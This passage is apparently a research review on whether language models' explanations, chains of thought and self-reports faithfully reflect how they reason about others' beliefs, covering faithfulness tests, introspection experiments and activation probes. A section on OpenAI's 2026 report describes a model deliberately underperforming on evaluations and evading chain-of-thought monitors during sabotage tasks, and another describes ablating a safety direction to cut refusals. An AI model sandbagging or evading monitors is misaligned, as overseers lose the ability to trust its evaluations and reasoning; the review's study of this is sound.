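Almost any explanation of an answer about Anna will mention what she saw, because that is the standard reason to give. The Jordan example has the same problem to a lesser degree. A fair test must therefore also change something that a model is unlikely to cite. One candidate is the word "thinks", which made the OLMo 2 model that Rivière and colleagues tested more inclined to ascribe a false belief. If that word changed an answer about Anna from "red" to "blue", a faithful explanation would have to mention it, and "She did not see the repainting" would be incomplete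 even if true and persuasive.

If a model passed both parts of the test, we would know that the sentence about what Anna could see affected its answer and that its explanation reflected this. We would not know whether the model had represented her belief, because it could have followed a rule about what she could see and explained that faithfully. To find out, we would have to examine its activations.

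### Studies of reasoning about beliefs

At least one study examines faithfulness in belief attribution itself. *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind* (2026), from the University of Duisburg-Essen, introduces a handmade set of ordinary and altered false-belief stories, with the valid chains of reasoning for each correct answer. It proposes measures of whether a model's reasoning is correct and how faithful its final answer is to that reasoning. A faithfulness measure can detect a model whose reasoning supports "blue" but whose answer is "red". Researchers would still need to change the wording and compare the responses to detect a model whose reasoning leaves out the word "thinks".

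*Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) offers less direct evidence. If a model answers "blue" because "she did not see the repainting", then giving it that fact should help. The paper gave models correct information about which characters had perceived what, but this hardly helped, and they still did worse on false beliefs than on true ones. Those models are now old, but the result shows that having the right premise in the prompt was not enough for them to draw the right conclusion.

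*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) supplied reasons along with the answers. Its main subject, Jev, chooses among fixed options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. On belief and other mental-state questions it had already answered correctly, Jev scored 96.4% when asked again without reasons and 99.0% when each option came with a reason that supported it. When the researchers swapped the reasons, accuracy fell to 25.3%. In the cup story, this swap would mean choosing between "blue, because she watched the repainting" and "red, because she did not see it". Adding neutral text instead left accuracy at 96.8%, so the extra words did not cause the drop.

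They also had eight models, most of them ordinary language models, choose from all combinations of answers and reasons. Each model picked the right reason with a wrong answer more often than the right answer with a wrong reason. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 23.8% and 13.0%. This shows that a model can recognise a good reason about somebody's mental state and fail to connect it with the answer it supports. It doesn't measure whether models explain themselves faithfully, because the reasons were given to them.

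Training can also make the written reasoning nearly disappear. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on belief questions, rewarding correct answers and the use of a set format with a space for reasoning, but not the content of the reasoning. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights on HiToM, the benchmark of nested beliefs, rose from 40.67% to 79.17% while its responses became 88.4% shorter. Another copy, trained only to give the right answers, reached 80.50%. These models could therefore answer most of the questions without writing out who believed what.

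A larger model, with seven billion weights, continued to write coherent accounts of what each character knew. When Lu and colleagues gave these accounts to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy on the hardest questions improved, even with the concluding sentence removed. The accounts therefore contained useful information about the characters' beliefs. But the model that wrote them may not have relied on them, because a copy trained without written reasoning scored slightly higher on HiToM (86.5% against 84.5%).

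### Cutting and replacing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it by changing that reasoning. In one version, they stop the model partway through and make it answer immediately. If the answer is the same as it would have been after the full reasoning, the model didn't need the rest of the text to reach it. In another, they insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the final answer doesn't change, the model either noticed the mistake or wasn't relying on that step. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this type in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied.

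The inserted text needs careful design. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tell the model that writes the flawed reasoning not to state or hint at the final answer, since the model under test might otherwise just copy it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses wrong steps that match the style of the original, as well as paraphrases that keep all of its information. Paraphrases are a useful control because if rewording "Anna was in the garden" as "Anna had gone outside" changes the answer, the answer depends on more than the reasoning's meaning.

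A related test measures whether the reasoning helps predict what the model will do next. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second system, the simulator, reads the model's reasoning and predicts the model's answer to an altered question. In the cup example, it might read "Anna had left the room, so she thinks it is blue" and predict what the model will answer if Anna instead watches through the window. A simulator that knows how people think could often guess correctly without the reasoning, so the test should count only how much the reasoning improves its predictions.

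### When a model settles on an action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the cutting method to follow a model's decisions as they formed. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to reach a goal in a small grid, collecting a key to open a locked door on the way. At each step it saw the whole map, wrote a chain of thought and moved left, right, up or down. The study concerns the model's beliefs about its environment, such as where the walls are and whether it has the key. The grid contains no other agent whose beliefs the model could track.

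The researchers interrupted 1,276 decisions at a total of 98,310 points and made the model choose a move each time. They defined *commitment* as the earliest point after which its preferred move no longer changed. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could also identify where the written reasoning settled on a move. The model's preference had stopped changing before that point in all but one of these decisions (99.87%), with a median lead of 523 tokens.

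The 99.87% is less surprising than it looks. Once the text states a move, an interrupted model will usually choose that move, so the preference could hardly settle later unless the model switched moves. The lead of 523 tokens is more informative, because for several hundred words the text read as if the choice were still open, although an interrupted model would already have chosen the move the text later stated. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative".

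The written reasoning is still of some use. Before the model committed to a move, its preferred move changed six times on average, and the average probability of its final choice rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the text to 0.92 in the last quarter. This probability rose in nearly the same way before the text had proposed any move, so the model wasn't simply repeating a choice it had already written down.

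The text could also change the decision. When the researchers combined the map from one decision with the reasoning from another, the model gave the reasoning's original move a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 and the map's original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct reversed every decision in which the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of those in which that probability was at least 0.95. These sentences state the answer outright, which Han and colleagues forbid, so the reversals are better evidence that the model follows written instructions than that it relies on the logic of its own argument.

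Okcu and colleagues also compared the model's moves with what it reported about the map when they asked it separately. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with a change in whether one of its reports was correct. They describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. A model can therefore fail to act on what it correctly reports even when the task doesn't involve other minds, which makes it less likely that the failures in SimpleToM and Ackerman's game are all due to a missing theory of mind.

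In Anna's story, the same method could show whether a model would already answer "blue" before it writes that she did not see the repainting. If so, writing that sentence didn't produce the preference for "blue", though the model may have used the same fact while reading the story.

### Where explanations do better

Larger models do better on a different test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a text and then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would change. They counted an edit as faithful if the model did change its answer when it read the edited text afresh. The share of faithful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The models ranged from one billion to just over 70 billion weights, or about six doublings.

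This is compatible with Lanham and colleagues' results. They tested whether models need their written reasoning, and a larger model may not need it for a task that is easy for it. Kalyvas and colleagues tested whether a model can find a change that reverses its answer. Their tasks were judging whether a film review is positive and how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Anyone who understands a review can reverse its verdict, so the larger models may have succeeded because they write and classify better, not because they know more about themselves. To test self-knowledge, we could compare a model's success at reversing its own answers with its success at reversing another model's.

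A prompt can make explanations look better than they are. When the models first had to identify the reason for their classification, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked as important, but the edits were less likely to change the models' answers.

Written reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, according to 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. In Ackerman's game, several models only recognised that they might have missed something when they could reason in writing, so the writing probably contributed to their answers. There is less reason to expect faithful reasoning about a simple false-belief story, because recent models can often answer questions about it immediately.

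### Whether faithfulness is the right standard

Levy and colleagues, also cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, question whether a chain of thought is a description at all. They suggest treating it as an "externalized computational state", like the digits people write down during long multiplication. The digits are essential to the result, but nobody expects them to explain how the person knows that seven times eight is 56. On this view, leaving out a hint makes the notes incomplete but doesn't mean the model has misdescribed itself. This seems reasonable for working notes, but less convincing for a statement like "I kept track of what Anna saw", which is presented as a description of the process.

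Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, keep faithfulness as a standard but doubt the tests for it. A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and a missing comma can change its answer. If researchers remove the words that an explanation cites, the model may use general knowledge instead and give the same answer. They also want explanations to help people make decisions, in addition to being faithful, since nobody can safely act on an explanation that misstates the reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need testing.

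Better controls can deal with part of this criticism. Suppose changing "cannot" to "can" alters the answer about Anna in 60% of runs, while changing "garden" to "yard" alters it in 5%. The 55-point difference is a fairer estimate of how much her view of Ben matters than a single changed answer.

A more basic limit is that all of these tests compare one piece of output with another. Parcalabescu and Frank, whom Cheah and colleagues cite, point out that many faithfulness measures test whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than whether they are faithful. An inconsistency can show that a stated reason is wrong or incomplete, but consistency is weaker evidence that the reason is right, because a model could learn to mention whatever usually changes its answers.

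### What OpenAI reported about reasoning text in 2026

AI companies have a practical interest in this question because they use chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called this method valuable but "fragile".

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had lower *monitorability* than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the model's system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, this word means the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include such information. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately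 do badly on evaluations without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests where it told Astra to evade the monitors. It also found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it rates Astra as less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But the system card also reports lower monitorability on the standard evaluations, so the decline isn't limited to tests where the model was told to evade monitors.

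Monitorability is narrower than faithfulness. A model whose chain of thought conceals sabotage might still reason openly about Anna, where there is nothing to conceal. The result matters more for Nguyen's worry that a model might misrepresent its theory of mind during an evaluation. If Astra can underperform on purpose without its chain of thought revealing it, reading the chain of thought is not a dependable way to rule out such misrepresentation.

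Later models may be even harder to read. Astra uses *looped Transformers*, which pass the text through the same layers several times so the model can compute more without writing more. The safety experts interviewed in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

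The LessWrong post on hint tests notes that many of the newest models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already show users only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, outside researchers can't tell from it whether the model never wrote about the hint or the summary left it out.

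## Experiments on whether models can report their own internal states

Researchers can ask a model about its internal states instead of reading its chain of thought. The answer is useful only if it depends on the state it describes, so most experiments use a state that researchers have set, measured or trained into the model, which lets them check the report against it.

### What makes a report introspective

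In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) call a report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. In one of their two examples, a Google Gemini model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, claiming to have read the poem aloud several times. It could not have done that, and Comșa and Shanahan think the description most likely imitates how human writers talk about their work.

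The second example is about *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. It nearly always picks the most probable token at a low temperature, and picks improbable ones more often as the temperature rises. A model can't look up this setting, but it can judge whether the text it has just written looks predictable or erratic. If it judges correctly, Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report.

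In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this is too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report a fever, but so could anybody else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore say that a model introspects only if it has privileged access, meaning that its process for learning about its internal state is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

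Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description (*grounding*).
3. This influence stays inside the model and doesn't pass through text the model has already written (*internality*).
4. The model has internally registered that it is in this state, and the description comes from that (*metacognitive representation*).

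Lindsey explains the fourth criterion with the example of a model whose activations researchers push towards the word "love". When they ask what it is thinking about, it starts with the natural phrase "I am thinking about" and then writes "love", because the push has made that the most probable next word. The report is accurate and grounded, but the model may not have registered anything about its own state before it produced the word.

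The three definitions disagree about a correct temperature report:

| Definition | Is it introspection? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Yes | The temperature affected the report by way of the text |
| Song and colleagues | No | Another model could judge the same text equally well |
| Lindsey | No | The influence passed through text the model had written |

Song and colleagues also tested whether the reports were correct. They had four GPT and Gemini models write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence at various temperatures and then judge the temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were no more accurate than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than another model did. So these reports would usually not meet even the most lenient definition.

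If a model has already written "Anna thinks it is blue", it can infer from its own answer that it must have taken her absence into account. Comșa and Shanahan's more lenient definition could count that inference as introspection, but Lindsey's could not.

### Predicting one's own answers

One way to test for privileged access is to compare how well two models predict the behavior of one of them. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of what it would write to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to reply without written reasoning.

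They trained one model on 30,000 such questions about itself and a second model on the same questions about the first. If the training examples were all the first model had to go on, the second should have predicted it about equally well. But on new kinds of prompts, each model was better at predicting itself:

| Model to be predicted | Predicts itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
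| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't be due to one being the better predictor in general. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, without asking it anything about itself. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new ones 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

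They suggest that the models predict themselves by *self-simulation*, internally working out what they would write and then reading off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed to predict longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. It would also limit what self-prediction can tell us about Anna. A model that answers by naming the first colour in the story could correctly predict that it would answer "blue" by running the same shortcut, without any information about how it gets its answers.

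The advantage also disappeared for a more practical question, whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer. Llama predicted this correctly about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a further objection. GPT-4o may predict Llama poorly because the two are very different, in which case a more similar model might do just as well as Llama itself. They tested 21 open-weight models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. For pairs of sentences where one is grammatical, they measured a model's internal preference directly:

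preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own preferences more closely than they match those of a very similar model. One model's answers did match another's preferences better when the two models were more similar, but the researchers found no extra advantage when they compared a model's answers with its own preferences. They got the same result when they asked models which of two words better continued a text.

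This test is demanding because if a model answers by simulating itself, its near-twin will simulate almost the same thing, leaving little difference to detect. The two studies also tested models differently. Binder and colleagues' models predicted themselves poorly before training, and Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train theirs at all. Models can probably learn to report some simple facts about what they would do, but the evidence that they can do this without training is much weaker.

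### Reporting a concept that researchers inject

Lindsey tested introspection by changing a model's activations. To *inject* a concept, researchers record the activations for a text that involves the concept and for a similar text that doesn't, then add the difference to the model's activations while it does something else. In one example, the concept was text in capital letters. Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. The model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting.

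Opus 4.1 and the slightly older Opus 4 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength for the injection. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to notice one. The model also reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. These results meet the first three criteria, but Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the fourth. A model that was merely inclined to write "shouting" would have no particular reason to answer "yes" when asked whether it noticed an unexpected thought.

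With these rates, a positive report is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose there is an even chance that researchers have injected a concept. If the model reports and names it, they almost certainly have. If it reports nothing, the probability is still

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 1.00) ≈ 44%,

so its denial has hardly changed our estimate.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked Claude about it. Claude said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. This suggests that Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text. It also shows that a report can depend on a model's internal states and still be wrong about why a word appeared, since Lindsey had inserted the word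 both times.

Lindsey cautions that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Even when Claude correctly identified the concept, it may have made up the rest of its description, such as the claim that the thought felt overly intense. These experiments also predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure may not apply to current models.

### The components behind such a report

One criticism of this research is that a model might simply become more inclined to say "yes" when its activations are disturbed. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task designed to avoid this problem. The researchers show the model ten labelled words and inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model then has to name the affected position or answer "none", and the researchers score only the first token of its answer. A general inclination to say "yes"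 wouldn't help it pick the right position.

Qwen3 4B named the correct position in 54% of trials with an injection, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%, averaged over several kinds of labels. Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. The researchers chose concepts that the models were good at locating, so the rates would probably be lower for other concepts. False alarms were also common in some versions. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one.

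Zou and colleagues then looked for the *attention heads* responsible, which are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. They found two groups:

- About 3–4% of each model's heads, which they call *gate heads*, influence whether the model reports an injection. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with values from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. The reverse replacement made it report injections that hadn't happened.
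- One or two *router heads* in a later layer influence which position it names. When the researchers redirected these heads to a different word, the models tended to name that word's position instead.

Restoring the gate heads to their undisturbed values suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried information about the position. A model can therefore contain information about its own state while its output denies that anything has happened, which is a more specific reason to distrust denials than a low detection rate.

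It is still unclear what these heads detect. Singh and colleagues, whom Zou and colleagues cite, argue that models may only be detecting that something is abnormal. Zou and colleagues would still call this introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Even then, an anomaly detector would be of little use for a report about Anna, because keeping track of what she believes isn't an anomaly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives some reason to think the mechanism is broader. It found a moderate overlap between the heads involved in reporting injected changes and those involved in reporting signals that arise in the model's ordinary processing. Those signals were simple, though, and the paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without being trained for it.

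A model may also have states that it can't describe. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) examine which of its representations a model can put into words. If a model can't put its representation of Anna's belief into words, that representation could still determine its answer about her.

### Reporting what training has instilled

Researchers can also train a model to behave in a certain way and then ask it about that behaviour. According to Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models could describe this tendency when asked.

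Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose on behalf of fictitious characters. For example, it might choose for "Gregor Samsa" between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight and trained the model to pick the machine with the higher total score, but never told it the weights. They could then compare the weights they had assigned with the weights that best fitted the model's choices and the weights the model reported when asked. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines was little help in guessing them.

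A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could report what it had learned. At an early checkpoint, the weights behind its choices correlated 0.82 with the target weights but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, though the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

They found that the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint. Their explanation is that the information has to be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. They also compared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the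 two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. We would expect this if accurate reports draw on the same information as the choices.

This experiment is unusually close to our question because the preferences belong to somebody else. When the model reports that Gregor Samsa cares most about noise, it is both ascribing a desire to him and describing what determines its own choices. But the model learned his preferences from many training examples and stored them in its weights, whereas it has to work out Anna's belief from a single story and hold it in its activations. It may not be able to report a belief held there in the same way.

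Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say whether their answer would change without part of the prompt, such as a hint. The explanations in the training data described how a model had behaved before this training. The model's behaviour then shifted slightly, so some of those explanations no longer applied. In those cases, the trained model's own explanations matched its current behaviour instead of its old behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements about a user and 63% for refusals. It had never been trained on explanations of its new behaviour, so it can't have just memorised the right ones.

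This worked only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its answers close to the original ones. They then copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Across layers and positions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without that restriction. Some correlation is unsurprising because the model reads the same question in both cases, but the difference between the two models suggests that the explanations had come to depend more on what produced the answers. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model is aware of its own processing, and they tested only whether a given cue mattered, not how the model used it.

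### Reports that follow the wording

Reports about more general states have done worse. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task in which a system rejected every piece of data they submitted, each time for a new reason. With every action, the model had to rate from 1 to 7 how unpleasant its state was. It could also use a tool described as resetting its "internal processing state" and relieving strain. The tool only returned a message saying the reset was complete.

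After using the tool with the soothing description, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had much less effect. The soothing description was enough to produce the drop even when the tool's reply was neutral. In two of the four models, the effect persisted when they were instructed to ignore soothing language and rate only their progress.

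The ratings were therefore a poor guide to how the task was going. Szeider acknowledges that they may still have been accurate reports of an internal state, because the description may have changed that state. Researchers have to measure the state separately to tell whether the reports were accurate.

### When the question changes the state

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) made such a measurement for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. For each state, the researchers built a probe from the difference between the model's activations under opposite instructions, such as to act happy or to act sad.

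The researchers checked the probes in two ways. First, they pushed activations along a probe's direction, and a separate model judged that the tone of the replies changed as expected. Second, they gave models opposite instructions. For example, the probe score was usually higher when they told a model to respond in the happiest way possible than when they told it to do the opposite. The difference was significant for 31 of the 32 combinations of model and state.

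After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so that neither could affect the rest of the conversation. They compared the rating with two probe scores, one taken during the model's last reply before the question and one at the start of its answer.

| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Change in rating per unit of probe score (both in standard deviations), average for each state | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
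| Combinations with a positive, significant association | 13 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| Variance in ratings that the probe explained in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

The last row compares partly different combinations, so it isn't a before-and-after measurement of the same cases. Even where there was a clear association, the state before the question, which is the one we want to know about, explained almost none of the differences in ratings. Over a conversation, average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for all three fell.

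Asking the question moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of a reply to the user's actual next message. A question about the length of the last reply moved them by the same amount, so the effect doesn't depend on asking about feelings. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary replies, so the scores may have shifted because the reply was a one-digit answer, rather than because of a change of mood.

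Pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. Martorell and Bianchi note that this suggests the causal link Comșa and Shanahan ask for. But the ratings weren't specific to the state being rated. The rating was more closely associated with the probe for that state than with any of the other three probes in only 9 combinations. A model's rating of its interest, for example, might depend more on the pattern for wellbeing than on the pattern for interest.

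The self-ratings also weren't very specific to the model. Martorell and Bianchi asked each model to rate the user, and to rate "the assistant" in the third person. Its ratings of itself had an association of 0.31 to 0.44 with its ratings of the assistant, and 0.27 to 0.38 with its ratings of the user. Their conclusion that the ratings change little when the question is about the user is a little strong, since associations of this size leave plenty of room for the ratings to differ. But asking about the user instead of the model made hardly more difference than replacing "you" with "the assistant". The models may have been rating the mood of the conversation as a whole. This explanation also fits a finding by Sofroniew and colleagues, cited by Martorell and Bianchi, that emotion probes track the emotions of any character in a text.

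Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings were no closer to their state before the question. All the models were fairly small, ran in a compressed form, and answered without written reasoning, so the largest current systems might do better.

### Denying that one has a mind

A chatbot asked how it knows what another person thinks may reply that it is only a language model and has no mind. Companies often train their models to avoid claiming to have minds, so this reply may not be evidence that the chatbot lacks theory of mind. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, tested whether such training also affects the ability to reason about other minds.

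The researchers used Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models. To undo part of the safety training, they computed the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and removed this "safety direction" from the activations while the model ran. The models then refused far fewer requests. They also ascribed significantly more consciousness, agency and sentience to themselves, and their ratings of how much mind chatbots have rose by 2.28 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

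Their scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks didn't change significantly. The differences were +2.4 points on MoToMQA, which asks about nested mental states, +0.8 on SimpleToM and −4.2 on HiToM. The fall on HiToM was close to the usual threshold for significance, so this study alone can't rule out a modest effect. However, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) later found changes of only +0.2 points on HiToM and −1.4 on MoToMQA.

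Kim and colleagues also compared activation patterns in Llama before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions safely. After the training, the pattern for ascribing minds to non-human things was more opposed to the safety direction, but the pattern for theory-of-mind questions had barely changed relative to that direction.

So a trained denial of having a mind tells us very little about whether a model can track Anna's belief. A claim to have a mind also tells us very little, since the altered models made stronger claims without answering the questions significantly better. The study shows that what models say about their own minds can change a great deal while their answers about other people's minds stay roughly the same. It doesn't show that the models represent beliefs, and its benchmarks have the usual weaknesses of question tests.

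### From these reports to a report about Anna

None of these experiments tested whether a model can report how it tracks another agent's belief. They do make it plausible that a report such as "I kept track of what Anna saw" could depend on the model's activations and not just on the text. But they also suggest that researchers would need to measure those activations before asking, because the question could lead the model to work out what Anna saw. In that case, the report would be true of the model only after the question, and not when it answered "blue".

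A model that can report injected concepts may not be able to report what it represents about other minds. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model could have a separate mechanism for each internal state it can report, because each attention head extracts only particular information. An injected concept is also an unusually strong, artificial disturbance, and the model only has to report its presence. "I kept track of what Anna saw" is instead a claim about how the model reached a conclusion. Guo and colleagues' trained explanations are closer to this kind of claim, but even a faithful explanation could describe a shortcut that didn't involve tracking what Anna saw.

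Self-prediction experiments are also hard to adapt to false-belief stories. Nearly any observer would predict that a capable model will answer "blue" on an ordinary story, so the model can't show an advantage in predicting itself. Researchers would need stories on which similar models give different answers, such as those where the word "thinks" causes some models to answer incorrectly.

Researchers using concept injection here would need to ask a more careful question. Suppose they changed the pattern for Anna's belief to green, and the model then said that she thinks the cup is green. That answer would be good evidence about the pattern, but it wouldn't be introspection, for the same reason that writing "love" wasn't in Lindsey's example. To show introspection, the model would have to report something about its own state, for instance that its view of Anna doesn't fit the story it has read.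 Researchers would first have to find the pattern that carries Anna's belief, and they can't locate it from self-reports. Some researchers have trained separate systems to describe a model's activations in words, but most start with probes.

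## Reading others' beliefs from a model's activations

To find a pattern that encodes Anna's belief, researchers usually start with a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier that can be applied to activations.

### A linear probe, step by step

Suppose Anna either watches the repainting or misses it, and the story is followed by a statement about the cup. Each combination gets two labels:

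| Anna and the repainting | Statement | True from Anna's point of view? | True in the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She watches it | The cup is red | Yes | Yes |
| She watches it | The cup is blue | No | No |
| She misses it | The cup is red | No | Yes |
| She misses it | The cup is blue | Yes | No |

The researchers then take four steps:

1. They write many such stories about other characters and objects, each in all four versions.
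2. They run every version through the model and record the activations at the last token, which gives a list of numbers *x*.
3. On most of the stories, they fit a logistic regression, which turns *x* into a probability *p* that the statement is true from the character's point of view.
4. They test the probe on the remaining stories, counting any *p* above 0.5 as "yes".

The formula for the third step is

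p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *x*, *w·x* is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights, and *b* is a constant. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where *y* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If *w·x* + *b* comes to 2, then *p* is about 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the right label is "yes" and 2.13 if it is "no", so confident mistakes cost a lot. The language model itself stays the same throughout. A second probe, fitted to the last column of the table, shows how well the activations carry the plain facts.

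Guessing gives 50% on either label, but the label for Anna is harder to read. Whether the statement is true for her depends on both whether she watched and the cup's colour, and neither fact is enough alone. A linear probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can't combine the two facts as needed. If the activations carried them separately, the best linear rule would get three of the four versions right, or 75%, and logistic regression would typically do no better than guessing. Accuracy clearly above 75% therefore suggests that the model has already combined what Anna saw with what the statement describes.

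### Two points of view in Mistral

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) applied this method to two open-weight models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, using stories from the BigToM benchmark. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. The story ends with Noor either seeing the swap or not seeing it. The researchers trained separate probes on every attention head for Noor's point of view and for an all-knowing reader's. They also trained joint probes to give both labels at once.

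These are the results for Mistral's best heads, averaged over 100 random divisions of the stories into training and test sets:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The all-knowing reader's view | 97.8% | 50% |
| The character's view | 78.3% | 50% |
| Both together | 79.0% | 25% |

Many attention heads encoded the reader's view. Most heads predicted the character's view no better than chance, and the exceptions were in the middle layers. For DeepSeek, the paper reports accuracies only as colour maps, which also show higher values for the reader's view.

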